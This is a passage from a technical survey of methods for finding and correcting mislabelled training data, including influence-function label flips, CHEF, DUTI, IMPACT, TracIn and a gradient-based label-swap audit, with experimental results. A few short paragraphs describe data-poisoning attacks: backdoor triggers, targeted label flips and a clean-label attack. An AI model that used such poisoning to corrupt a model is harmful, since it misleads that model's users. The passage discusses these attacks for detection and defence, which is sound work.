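Some similar methods find label errors by perturbing the input instead of the label. *NoiseGPT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the observed label fixed, mixes features from other images into the suspect image, and uses a model that handles both images and text to estimate the probability that the label matches. As the image is disturbed, this probability tends to drop steadily if the label is correct, but fluctuates if it is wrong. *NoiseGPT* tries other labels only to correct an example it has already flagged, and it takes them from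 the classes to which a second model, CLIP, assigns the highest probability.

### When the guidance goes wrong

When classes are similar, it is harder to choose which examples to relabel by their loss. Suppose annotators label 20% of cats "dog" and the model learns to reproduce that rate. The model then gives "dog" a probability of 0.20 for a typical cat, so a cat with that wrong label has a loss of only 1.61. If the same errors were spread evenly over nine classes, each wrong label would have a probability of about 0.022 and a loss of 3.81. This difference probably explains much of the rise from 13% to 49% in the share of errors that the final loss missed on CIFAR-100. But similar classes can make the new label easier to choose, because the most probable alternative is more likely to be the true class.

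Overconfidence is a problem when it varies between classes. If a model gives the observed label an average probability of 0.80 for dogs and 0.60 for foxes, a correctly labelled fox at 0.50 ranks as more suspect than a mislabelled "dog" at 0.60. Dividing each probability by its class average reverses the order, giving 0.83 for the fox and 0.75 for the "dog". Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class for much the same reason. This adjustment can't detect a wrong label to which the model gives a probability of 0.99.

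Loss is less reliable for finding wrong labels once the model has fitted them. When Li and colleagues removed the training examples with the highest loss under the finished model, on average 75.3% of them had wrong labels. That is much better than guessing, but when their gradient-based audit removed the same number of examples, 93.7% had wrong labels. Fitting the errors may affect the choice of new label less. A network can learn to call one cat a "dog" and still rank "cat" second, so that the most probable alternative is still a good guess.

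Using an earlier checkpoint helps only if the model has already learned something. Xu and colleagues give their flips less influence at first because they consider an undertrained model's predictions unreliable. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, accuracy was 76.1% with this gradual start and 53.6% when the flips had full influence throughout. The difference on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1 points, so starting early doesn't always reduce accuracy much.

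Another option is to train the model so that it fits fewer label errors. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) introduces two loss functions for this purpose, which improved error detection in nearly all of its experiments. *Planning to Learn* (2026) introduces another loss. By the end of training on MNIST with 30% noise, a model trained with this loss gave the flipped labels about a third of the probability that a model trained with cross-entropy gave them.

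Backdoors can reverse the loss ranking, because poisoned examples have low losses once the network has learned the trigger. Confusion training therefore discards the highest-loss examples after each round, which raises the share of poisoned examples among the rest. Relabelling only the highest-loss examples would miss most of the poisoned ones.

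## Estimating the effect of a label change without retraining

On a large dataset, it would take far too long to retrain the model after every possible label change and measure its loss on a set V of trusted examples. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, replace each retraining with a calculation on the trained model. Statisticians developed them mostly for small linear models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to larger ones.

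### From a new label to new parameters

Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(x, y) the loss on an input x with label y. The goal of training is to find the θ that minimises R(θ), the average loss over all n training examples. The gradient of R, the vector of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero at that minimum.

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average. To replace label y with y′, we move that weight from (x, y) to (x, y′), so that training now minimises

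R(θ) + (1/n)[ℓ(x, y′) − ℓ(x, y)]

The minimum shifts by some amount Δθ. For a small shift, the gradient of R goes from zero to about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. At the new minimum the total gradient must be zero again:

HΔθ + (1/n)[∇ℓ(x, y′) − ∇ℓ(x, y)] ≈ 0

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to θ. Solving for the shift gives

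Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹[∇ℓ(x, y′) − ∇ℓ(x, y)]

The bracket is the change in the example's push on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of H, converts that push into a shift in the parameters, which is large in directions where the rest of the data barely constrains the model and small where moving would quickly raise the loss on other examples. (Koh and Liang's paper has an extra minus sign at this step, which doesn't follow from their derivation.) The method works for labels even though a label can't be halfway between "dog" and "cat", because weight can move gradually from one label to the other.

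The last step converts the shift into a predicted change in loss on the trusted examples. If g is the gradient of the average loss on V, then

effect(i, c) ≈ gᵀΔθ = −(1/n) gᵀH⁻¹[∇ℓ(x, c) − ∇ℓ(x, y)]

As before, a negative effect is an improvement.

Writing out H is impractical for most networks. Even Koh and Liang's linear digit classifier has 7,840 parameters, so its H has 61 million entries. They instead compute the vector s = H⁻¹g using only products of H with other vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They can then reuse s for every training example and every candidate label.

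### The model's confidence cancels

For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, the bracket takes a simple form. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let e_y be the label vector, with a 1 in the position of class y and 0 elsewhere. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. The gradient for one example is Jᵀ(p − e_y), so

∇ℓ(x, y′) − ∇ℓ(x, y) = Jᵀ(p − e_y′) − Jᵀ(p − e_y) = Jᵀ(e_y − e_y′)

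The probabilities have gone. They remain in the estimate for removing the example, which is

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹Jᵀ(p − e_y)

The difference matters once a model has fitted a wrong label. Take the cat photograph labelled "dog", with the classes in the order cat, dog, bird:

| Model | Probabilities p | Removal: p − e_y | Relabelling as "cat": e_y − e_y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.90, −0.92, 0.02) | (−1, 1, 0) |
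| After fitting "dog" | (0.008, 0.990, 0.002) | (0.008, −0.010, 0.002) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The estimated effect of removing an example is exactly the average of the estimated effects of relabelling it as each class, weighted by the model's probabilities, because p − e_y equals the sum over all classes c of p_c(e_c − e_y). The average includes the observed label, which has an effect of zero. If a photograph is labelled "dog" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.99, keeping the label gets 99% of the weight, and the average is close to zero even if relabelling the photograph "cat" would help a lot. With two classes, the removal estimate is the flip estimate multiplied by 1 − p_y.

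The same algebra makes it cheap to compare new labels. The product Js contains one number per class, a_k, and

effect(i, c) ≈ (a_c − a_y)/n

Suppose n is 1,000 and the photograph's numbers are −12 for cat, 8 for dog and 1 for bird. Changing the label from "dog" to "cat" should lower the trusted loss by 0.020, and changing it to "bird" should lower it by 0.007. The best label is always the class with the lowest number, which is the class whose logit would rise most under a parameter update that lowers the trusted loss.

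The estimate still depends on the model's confidence, because H is computed from its probabilities for the training set and g from its probabilities for the trusted examples. If the model already predicts every trusted label with near certainty, g is close to zero and so is every estimated effect. This is a good reason to keep trusted examples out of training.

### Self-influence and TracIn

The usual baseline is a removal score that needs no trusted examples. Self-influence uses the suspect example itself as V, and estimates how much its own loss would rise if it left the training set:

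self-influence = (1/n) ∇ℓ(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Removing a correctly labelled cat image from the training data should make little difference to the model's prediction for that image, because many other cat images support the same label. If a cat image is labelled "dog", however, the model may predict "dog" only because it was trained on that image.

Koh and Liang tried this on 4,147 emails from the Enron1 spam dataset, using logistic regression on word counts. They flipped 10% of the labels at random, then simulated an inspector who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped label. Over 40 repeats, the inspector found flipped labels faster this way than by checking the emails with the highest training loss first, and much faster than by checking at random.

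Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it shrinks with the square of the gradient as the model fits a label. With two classes, it is proportional to (1 − p_y)², where p_y is the model's probability for the observed label. This factor falls from about 0.85 to 0.0001 as p_y rises from 0.08 to 0.99. H also changes during training and may offset part of the fall. The spam test doesn't establish how self-influence performs on a network that has memorised its errors.

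TracIn avoids H. At each saved checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and a trusted example's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate, then sums the results over all checkpoints. The sum approximates how much the updates from that training example reduced the trusted example's loss. These gradients also contain p − e_y, but the early checkpoints were saved before the model fitted the label, so some of the signal remains. A checker could also replace the training example's gradient at each checkpoint with the difference between its gradients under two labels, which would cancel the confidence in the suspect's own label as before.

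### Scoring every possible new label

Wu, Weimer and Davidson (2021), in *CHEF*, used a relabelling estimate to decide which labels human annotators should check. Their training labels came from automatic tools and were soft, such as 70% one class and 30% the other. Until someone verified an example, it counted in training for only a fraction γ of a verified one. CHEF computes a score for every unverified example and every class, predicting what would happen to the trusted loss if that class replaced the soft label and the example got its full weight. With ỹ for the soft label, the estimate is

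effect(i, c) ≈ −(1/n) gᵀH⁻¹Jᵀ[(ỹ − e_c) + (1 − γ)(p − ỹ)]

The term ỹ − e_c doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The change of weight reintroduces p, but multiplied by only 0.2 when γ is 0.8, the value in the main experiments. CHEF selects the examples with the most negative scores and, for each example, suggests the class that produced its score.

Wu and colleagues tested this on six two-class datasets with about 12,000 to 78,000 training examples, cleaning 100 labels in each. On three medical image datasets they started from random soft labels, so they could compare the suggested labels with the recorded ones. About 50 of the 100 suggestions would match by chance, but 95 matched on the MIMIC chest X-rays, 89 on retina photographs and 79 on the CheXpert chest X-rays.

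The effect on the classifiers was much smaller, as we would expect from cleaning 100 labels out of tens of thousands. Wu and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. When annotators supplied the new labels, selecting examples with CHEF gave a higher F1 on all six datasets than selecting them with the removal estimate, but only by 0.0005 to 0.006.

CHEF's suggested labels worked about as well as the annotators' labels, or slightly better. This is odd on the medical datasets, where the annotators were simulated and each was wrong only 5% of the time. A majority vote of three would be wrong less than 1% of the time, whereas CHEF's suggestions disagreed with the recorded labels in 5 to 21% of cases. Wu and colleagues point out that CheXpert's recorded labels come from an automatic tool and contain mistakes. But CHEF also picks whichever label should lower the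 trusted loss, which isn't always the true one. Its suggestions may therefore be fine for training a better classifier, but producing a correct dataset still requires an annotator.

### Flipping suspected anomalies

*IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies label flips to anomaly detection in time series such as heart recordings and server measurements. The training set contains a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled series, which the method initially treats as normal. In the main experiments, 2% of these supposedly normal series were anomalies and so had the wrong label.

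In simplified form, IMPACT's loss for a series with anomaly score f is f if the label is "normal" and max(0, a − f) if the label is "anomaly", where a is a fixed margin. As long as f is below a, flipping the label exactly reverses the gradient, so the estimated effect of a flip is always twice that of removal. IMPACT's flip estimate therefore gives the same ranking as removal and can't find errors that removal would miss. With cross-entropy and two classes, the ratio is instead 1/(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability the model gives the observed label. This ratio is 2 when the model is undecided and 100 when p_y is 0.99.

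The method flips the label of every "normal" series whose removal should lower the validation loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that these flips reduce that loss if the influence estimates are accurate and flipping a label reverses the gradient. The result follows almost directly from the selection rule, since the method flips only the labels where it predicts an improvement. The proof averages the effects of single flips and doesn't cover the effect of flipping many labels together.

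I'm also doubtful about using zero as the cut-off. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the training examples' gradients sum to zero, so their estimated influences on the validation loss also sum to zero. Unless every influence is zero, some examples will look harmful even when every label is correct, and a rule with this cut-off can flip correct labels.

Even so, the method worked well in practice. Zhou and colleagues measured AUC, here the chance that the finished model scores a random anomaly above a random normal series. These are averages over their eight datasets:

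| Treatment of suspected anomalies in training | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Keep them with the label "normal" | 0.680 |
| Leave them out | 0.710 |
| Flip them to "anomaly" | 0.719 |
| Flip randomly chosen series instead | 0.654 |

About three quarters of the improvement came from no longer training on the suspect examples as normal, which removing them also achieves. Flipping their labels rather than removing them added just under one percentage point on average, but about three on two of the four datasets in a harder test where all the labelled anomalies came from one class. These figures measure the performance of the finished anomaly detector, not the share of flips that were correct.

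### Searching for a set of changes

Scoring label changes one at a time can fail when many labels are wrong in the same way. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) illustrates this with an invented example in which a ministry hires some graduates of a school of magic. A fair employer would hire anyone with an education score above 0.5, but the historical labels are biased against well-educated graduates from non-magical families. Because the biased labels agree with one another, a model trained on them fits them well, and their losses may not stand out. Two trusted graduates with fair labels are enough to expose the problem, though far too few to train a good model.

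Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the model agree with the trusted examples. Ideally, it would solve this problem:

```
choose new labels Y' as close as possible to the observed labels Y
such that a model trained on Y'
    predicts every trusted label correctly, and
    predicts Y' on the training inputs
```

This is a two-level optimisation, because testing any choice of labels in the outer problem means solving an inner one, training the model. The number of possible label sets also makes an exhaustive search hopeless. Zhang and colleagues therefore let each new label be a set of class probabilities, which can change smoothly, and replace the strict conditions with penalties. DUTI then minimises the sum of three quantities:

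- the loss on the trusted examples, with more weight on those the expert is surer of;
- the loss on the training examples under their new labels;
- γ times the average probability moved away from the observed labels, where γ is now a penalty on changes and not CHEF's example weight.

DUTI improves the labels by gradient steps, which requires calculating how the trained parameters respond to a small change in each label. Moving probability from y to y′ for one example shifts the parameters at a rate of −(1/n)H⁻¹[∇ℓ(x, y′) − ∇ℓ(x, y)], which is the same as the influence estimate. DUTI repeats the calculation as the labels change and the model adapts to them, so later steps take account of earlier ones.

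The search starts from the largest γ that still lets some probability move away from the observed labels, then halves it repeatedly. After each round, DUTI flags the examples whose most probable new label differs from the observed one. It stops once it has flagged more examples than the expert is willing to check. DUTI ranks examples flagged in earlier rounds higher and uses the new probabilities to suggest replacement labels.

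Zhang and colleagues knew of no public dataset with a record of its labelling errors, so they simulated plausible errors in real data. They used kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, which make predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples. They report that DUTI identified the errors effectively and suggested suitable corrections. One of their baselines was an influence function for labels. As Wu and colleagues note, it used the slope with respect to the label but ignored the size and direction of the proposed change, so it was weaker than CHEF's estimate. Wu and colleagues also found that DUTI took so much computation that they ran it only once per dataset, whereas they could recompute CHEF's scores after every ten labels.

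An attacker could also search for a few decisive labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) examines how few label changes would alter the prediction for one chosen input. In that work, relabelling two zeros as fours made a classifier misread another zero. Koh and Liang describe a related method by Cadamuro and colleagues (2016), which starts from a wrong prediction and looks for a small set of training labels that would correct it if changed.

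Finding the fewest label flips that change a prediction is easier for some linear models, such as least-squares regression, where the score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights depend only on the inputs. Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, the score is −0.50, and the two largest positive weights on examples labelled −1 are 0.15 and 0.12. Flipping those two labels adds 0.30 and 0.24, which raises the score to 0.04 and changes the predicted class. If no other flip would raise the score as much, two is the minimum. In logistic regression, the effect of each flip depends on which other labels have changed, so choosing the flips with the largest separate effects may not give the smallest set.

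These examples show a weakness in searching for the smallest repair. The two relabelled zeros had correct labels, yet changing them was enough to control a prediction. If DUTI had to fit only one awkward trusted example, the smallest repair might be to relabel a few correctly labelled neighbours. More trusted examples, spread over more of the data, make this less likely.

### Where the estimates break down

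The formula treats H as constant as the parameters change. For a linear model with squared loss, H depends only on the inputs, so the estimated shift is exact for any number of label changes. With cross-entropy, H also depends on the predicted probabilities, and the error can be large when the model is confident.

Consider 100 identical emails and a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of spam. Changing labels from "legitimate" to "spam" has these effects:

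| Labels before the change | Labels changed | Estimated shift in log-odds | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 spam, 50 legitimate | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50 spam, 50 legitimate | 20 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 spam, 99 legitimate | 1 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 1 spam, 99 legitimate | 20 | 20.2 | 3.3 |

The estimate stays fairly accurate when the model is undecided, even for 20 label changes. When the model is 99% sure, the estimate is 44% too high for one change and about six times too high for 20. Cancelling the model's confidence in the bracket therefore keeps the signal from shrinking, but doesn't guarantee that its size is accurate.

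Training a neural network may also fail to reach a minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H. Koh and Liang used it on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished training. The predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. That is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and they tested removals, not label changes. They also continued training from the existing parameters after each removal, so the test doesn't include the variation from restarting with new random parameters.

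Wu and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their main experiments by training only a logistic regression on features from a frozen network. The estimate therefore leaves out any effect a new label would have on the earlier layers. When they tried CHEF's scores on convolutional networks, F1 rose from 0.751 to 0.806 on a dataset of factual claims, but only from 0.890 to 0.891 on the MIMIC X-rays.

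The SVM that Malossini and colleagues retrained thousands of times needs a different fix, which is to smooth its loss. The loss is straight except at one corner, so its second derivatives don't indicate how close an example is to the corner. Koh and Liang's estimates of the effect of removing a training example on a linear SVM were far too large until they smoothed the corner. The estimates then had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

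The effect of changing many labels at once is hard to estimate even for well-behaved models. Koh and Liang left open how to do it, because influence functions assume the model doesn't change much. Cleaning a few labels, retraining and scoring again is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence that it helps. On the tweets, CHEF reached an F1 of 0.670 when it cleaned labels in rounds of ten and 0.668 in a single batch of 100, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

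All of these methods can give wrong results if the trusted examples don't represent the data. The tweet dataset had only 37 trusted examples. Wu and colleagues found that the tweet with the most influential label was close to trusted tweets with negative labels. CHEF suggested "negative" for it, and the annotators had disagreed. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of CHEF's quality, but the tweet could equally be a correctly labelled positive one that happened to resemble a few negative ones. IMPACT's validation examples are a random 20% of the contaminated training set, so they are not trusted. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that IMPACT may mistake a rare group of normal series for anomalies if nothing else in the data resembles it.

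The choice of V can determine whether poisoned data is detectable. Relabelling an image that contains a backdoor trigger may have almost no effect on trusted images without the trigger. Koh and Liang also used influence functions to build a clean-label attack on a classifier of dogs and fish. They attacked 591 test images separately, and for 335 of them changed the prediction by making invisible changes to one of the 1,800 training images. A checker who knew which test image was targeted could put it in V and look for training images with unusual influence, but without that knowledge would have no reason to choose it.

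## Comparing an example's gradients under two labels

Influence estimates need trusted examples, which someone who takes over a finished model and its training set may not have. Li and colleagues designed the label-swap audit for this situation. It computes each example's gradient twice, once with the observed label and once with the most plausible alternative, and checks which gradient looks more typical of its label's class.

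### From two gradients to a flag

The audit begins by computing the gradient of one example's loss under its observed label y, with respect to some of the model's parameters. Li and colleagues use certain layers in the last four blocks of the network, which contain about 2.95 million parameters in one of their image models. The audit then takes the absolute value of every entry and divides by the total:

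q(y) = |∇ℓ(x, y)| / ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖₁

The entries of q(y) are nonnegative and add up to 1. Li and colleagues call this vector the gradient allocation. It shows which parameters have the largest gradients for the example, but not the size or sign of those gradients.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) had introduced allocations a month earlier, in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, to study why accuracy on the training data often keeps rising after accuracy on new data has levelled off. They discarded the signs because these depend on the label and can reverse between nearby checkpoints.

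Next, the audit averages the allocations of all examples with observed label c to get a class mean, μ_c. It compares allocations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have no parameters in common. The margin of an example under label y is

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − the largest cos(q(y), μ_c) among the other classes c

When y is the observed label, the audit leaves the example out of its own class mean. A positive margin means the example's allocation resembles its own class more than any other.

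The class that gives the largest similarity in the second term is the nearest other class, a. The audit now treats a as the label, computes a second gradient and allocation, q(a), and works out the margin m(a). It flags the example if

m(a) > m(y)

and proposes a as the new label. There is no threshold to choose, since the rule compares two numbers for the same example.

Suppose a tiny model has only three parameters, and the class means are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for dog and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for frog. A photograph of a cat has the label "dog". The similarities are:

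| Label used for the gradient | Allocation | Similarity to cat | Similarity to dog | Similarity to frog | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (observed) | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.659 | 0.00 |
| cat (nearest other class) | (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) | 0.996 | 0.538 | 0.592 | 0.40 |

The photograph resembles cats and dogs equally when it is labeled "dog". When it is labeled "cat", it matches the cats almost perfectly, and the next closest class is frog. The margin rises from 0.00 to about 0.40, so the audit flags the photograph and proposes "cat". A simpler rule that flagged only negative margins would have missed it.

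A layer's gradient is a sum of products of the layer's inputs, which depend on what is in the picture, and a label-dependent error signal passed back from the output. The mislabelled photograph, a cat labelled "dog", combines a cat's inputs with a dog's error signal, so its allocation falls between the two classes and doesn't match either well. Relabelling it "cat" makes the two factors consistent.

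### What survives fitting

The allocation is useful after training because the model's confidence in the observed label cancels. If z_c is the logit of class c, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ℓ(x, y) = Σ_c p_c ∇z_c − ∇z_y = −(1 − p_y) [∇z_y − Σ_{c≠y} r_c ∇z_c]

where r_c = p_c/(1 − p_y) is class c's share of the probability that the model doesn't give to y. The factor 1 − p_y multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so dividing by the total removes it. That is the whole proof. The relabelling estimate in the influence method got rid of the confidence by subtracting one gradient from another, whereas the audit does it by division.

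For the cat photograph labelled "dog" in the earlier example, 1 − p_y falls from 0.92 to 0.01 as the model fits the label. The loss and the size of the gradient also fall sharply, but the allocation doesn't.

The proof shows that fitting a label doesn't shrink the signal, but only experiments can show whether the pattern still points to the true class afterwards. The pattern can change because the shares r_c still depend on the model's probabilities. In the same example, cat's share of the remaining probability falls from 0.98 to 0.80 and bird's rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The gradients of the logits also change as the parameters do.

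The second gradient does not shrink this way. After fitting, the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.008, so the factor for the label "cat" is 0.992.

### With two classes, one gradient is enough

If there are only two classes, y and a, each class gets the whole of the remaining probability when the other is the label. The two gradients are then

∇ℓ(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)(∇z_y − ∇z_a)

∇ℓ(x, a) = (1 − p_a)(∇z_y − ∇z_a)

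The two gradients differ only in size and sign, and the allocation discards both, so q(a) = q(y). Changing the label only reverses the order of subtraction in the margin, so m(a) = −m(y). (Leaving the example out of its own class mean has a negligible effect with hundreds of examples per class.) The rule m(a) > m(y) therefore becomes m(y) < 0.

So for spam filters, tumour tests and other two-class problems, the audit effectively measures which class mean the example resembles more. Swapping the label adds no information, so the second gradient is wasted computation. Both labels also produce the same pattern, so the audit can't use the mismatch between the picture and the error signal that helped to expose the mislabelled cat.

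### Results on images

Li and colleagues tested the audit on a small vision transformer (ViT-S) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T), both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained each model for 40 epochs on datasets containing wrong labels, well past the point where accuracy on new images peaked. They repeated every setting five times and usually audited 5,000 randomly chosen training examples.

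The real wrong labels came from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR photographs; from CIFAR-10H, using one random annotator's label per image; and from Food-101N, which takes its labels from web searches. The synthetic ones replaced an example's label with either a random class or a similar one. By the end of training, the models predicted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

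The table gives the AUC for ViT-S at the end of training. AUC here is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong label as more suspect than a random correct one. The feature margin applies the same margin formula to the inputs of the network's final layer instead of to gradients.

| Labels (share wrong) | Label-swap | Loss | Gradient norm | Self-influence | Feature margin | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
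| CIFAR-10N, mildest set (9%) | 0.958 | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest set (40%) | 0.965 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.843 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100N (40%) | 0.912 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.869 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10H (5%) | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.962 |
| Food-101N (18%) | 0.876 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10, random classes (60%) | 0.995 | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.865 | 0.842 |
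| CIFAR-10, similar classes (20%) | 0.992 | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.822 | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes (40%) | 0.935 | 0.590 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.796 | 0.709 |

The main experiments covered 22 noisy settings across both networks, excluding the similar-class tests. In all 22, the label-swap score beat every other score that uses only the finished model. Its mean AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.888 for the next best score, the feature margin.

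*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends self-influence for deciding which labels to recheck, but self-influence did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments. They computed a simplified version, the squared length of the gradient, which leaves out the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. Their experiments therefore don't show how the full version would do on these models.

TracIn is a closer competitor, with a mean AUC of 0.935 that was not significantly different from the label-swap audit's, but it used five checkpoints from the training run. TracIn did better in eight of the ten settings with human annotators' labels, while the audit did better in all ten with synthetic random noise. Someone who has the checkpoints and wants to find annotators' mistakes has good reason to prefer TracIn.

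The audit had its biggest lead when the wrong labels were for similar classes. On CIFAR-100, where Li and colleagues changed 40% of each class's labels to a related class, the loss identified wrong labels little better than guessing. The audit scored 0.935, while confident learning scored 0.691 despite four extra training runs.

The same kind of test was harder with more classes. Li and colleagues trained ViT-S on 50,000 photographs of 1,000 species, again with 40% of the labels wrong. The audit's AUC was 0.991 when the wrong labels were random species and 0.852 when they were related species. The best other score computed from the finished model had AUCs of 0.971 and 0.778, respectively.

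The type of network made little difference to the audit. With a ResNet-50, the audit reached 0.958 on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and 0.905 on CIFAR-100N, while self-influence reached only 0.693 and 0.684. The ResNet-50 had batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics from the training batches. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that mislabelled examples stand out more by gradient norm in networks with such layers, so the simpler scores might have been expected to do well here.

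### Much weaker results on text

Li and colleagues also tested three language models on news articles with human labels and on three standard text tasks with 40% of the labels changed at random. The audit again outperformed the other scores computed from the finished model in all nine settings, but its mean AUC was only 0.723. Those other scores averaged 0.53 to 0.58, close to guessing. TracIn averaged higher than the audit, at 0.760.

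An AUC of 0.72 is a modest basis for deciding which labels to recheck, and the flags were worse than one would expect from that AUC. With the language model RoBERTa, the audit flagged about 2% of the wrong labels on the news articles. In the other settings where the models had fitted the wrong labels, it flagged between 5% and 29% of them on average.

On one task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, RoBERTa failed to fit the wrong labels in three of its five runs. The audit found 63 to 72% of the errors in three runs and only 4 to 7% in the other two, presumably the two in which the model had fitted them. If so, this suggests that the audit misses most errors in text once the model has fitted them, even though the confidence cancels for text exactly as it does for images.

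Having only two classes may contribute to the gap, but it can't fully explain it. The four two-class settings had a mean AUC of 0.68, and the five with three or four classes had a mean of 0.76, still far below the image results.

### Which parts of the audit matter

Li and colleagues changed one part of the audit at a time, using ViT-S and the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, where the full version has an AUC of 0.965:

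| Change | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keep the signs of the gradient entries | 0.765 |
| Don't divide by the total | 0.784 |
| Use only the final classification layer | 0.618 |
| Use only the last block | 0.919 |
| Use the last 12 blocks instead of four | 0.966 |
| Skip the second gradient and rank by m(y) | 0.960 |
| Use a random 1% of the parameters | 0.960 |

Cosine similarity already ignores the size of an example's own gradient, so dividing by the total must affect the results through the class means. Dividing gives every example the same weight in each mean. Without it, the examples with the largest gradients dominate, and a disproportionate number of those have wrong labels.

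Signs probably do harm because they mostly depend on the label. With two classes, for instance, changing the label reverses every sign, so a cat labelled "dog" would resemble the dogs partly because it shares their label, which is not evidence that the label is right.

The choice of layers matters most. Averaged over the 11 ViT-S settings, an audit based only on the final layer had an AUC of 0.957 after two epochs but 0.654 at the end of training. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, observed a similar loss of signal using effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the examples' final-layer gradients spread. This rank rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell afterwards. With half the labels wrong, 69 to 96% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the rank at its peak were mislabelled, depending on the network and dataset, but individual contributions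 weakened later in training.

Effective rank doesn't depend on the gradients' overall size, so smaller gradients alone can't explain why the signal weakened, and normalising the final layer's gradients would not be enough to recover it. Li and colleagues suggest that fitting changes the earlier layers' activations less, so those activations still reflect what is in the picture.

Their results on the proposed labels fit this explanation. Depending on the setting, the audit proposed the true class for 39 to 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%. Picking the nearest other class by the final layer's inputs gave the true class for at most 8%. This is a problem for the detector that Dang and colleagues propose, which assumes that a mislabelled example's final features stay close to those of its true class. That assumption may hold early in training, but it failed badly in these fitted models.

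All of these models started from pretrained networks. The audit might work less well on a network trained from scratch on wrong labels, because its middle layers would have no useful features from earlier training.

Adding the second gradient raises AUC only from 0.960 to 0.965, but it flags more of the errors. On the same labels, flagging negative margins found 64% of the errors and the full rule found 72%, at nearly the same precision. The difference can be much larger when most labels are wrong, because wrong labels then distort the class means. With 58% of labels wrong and a model trained for two epochs, the negative-margin rule flagged 4% of examples and the full rule flagged 59%.

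### Which wrong labels it misses

On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and on CIFAR-100N, the audit found 31 to 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network. Its precision was 0.94 to 0.98, so almost all the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged images and retraining improved accuracy despite the low recall. However, the share of flagged examples underestimates how much noise a dataset contains, and an unflagged label may well be wrong.

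The audit is worse at finding errors between classes that are easy to confuse. In CIFAR-100N, about a third of the wrong labels are from the same broader group as the true class, such as one kind of tree for another. With ViT-S, the audit found 28% of these and 54% of the others. In the species dataset, it found 97% of the wrong labels when they were random species and 49% when they were related species.

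Similar classes are only part of the difficulty, because annotators also tend to make mistakes on images that are hard to classify. When Li and colleagues created errors on randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images, keeping them within the same broader groups, the audit found 64% of them, more than twice the share it found among the annotators' errors. CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each image, provides more direct evidence. The audit found 39% of the wrong labels on images where at least 90% of annotators chose the true class, but only 11 to 18% on the rest. Malossini and colleagues also found that planted errors in tumour data were easier to detect than the samples that laboratory tests had cast doubt on.

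Bad labels are usually easier to find with an early checkpoint, if one exists. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the audit had an AUC of 0.992 after two epochs, while the plain loss had an AUC of 0.980. Sorting by that early loss would be good enough for many purposes, and it needs no gradients.

The species dataset with related-species errors was an exception. Its AUC rose from 0.756 after two epochs to 0.854 after ten, by which time the model had fitted 95% of the wrong labels. After two epochs, the model probably couldn't yet tell many related species apart, so even the audit had little information to use. The earliest available checkpoint is therefore not always the best choice.

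### No test on deliberate poisoning

Li and colleagues tested the audit on wrong labels from annotators, web searches and simulated noise, but not on poisoned data. An attacker who flips labels at random would produce much the same errors as the simulated noise, so the audit would probably find many of them. Its main weakness is with images near the boundary between two similar classes, which an attacker could choose to mislabel.

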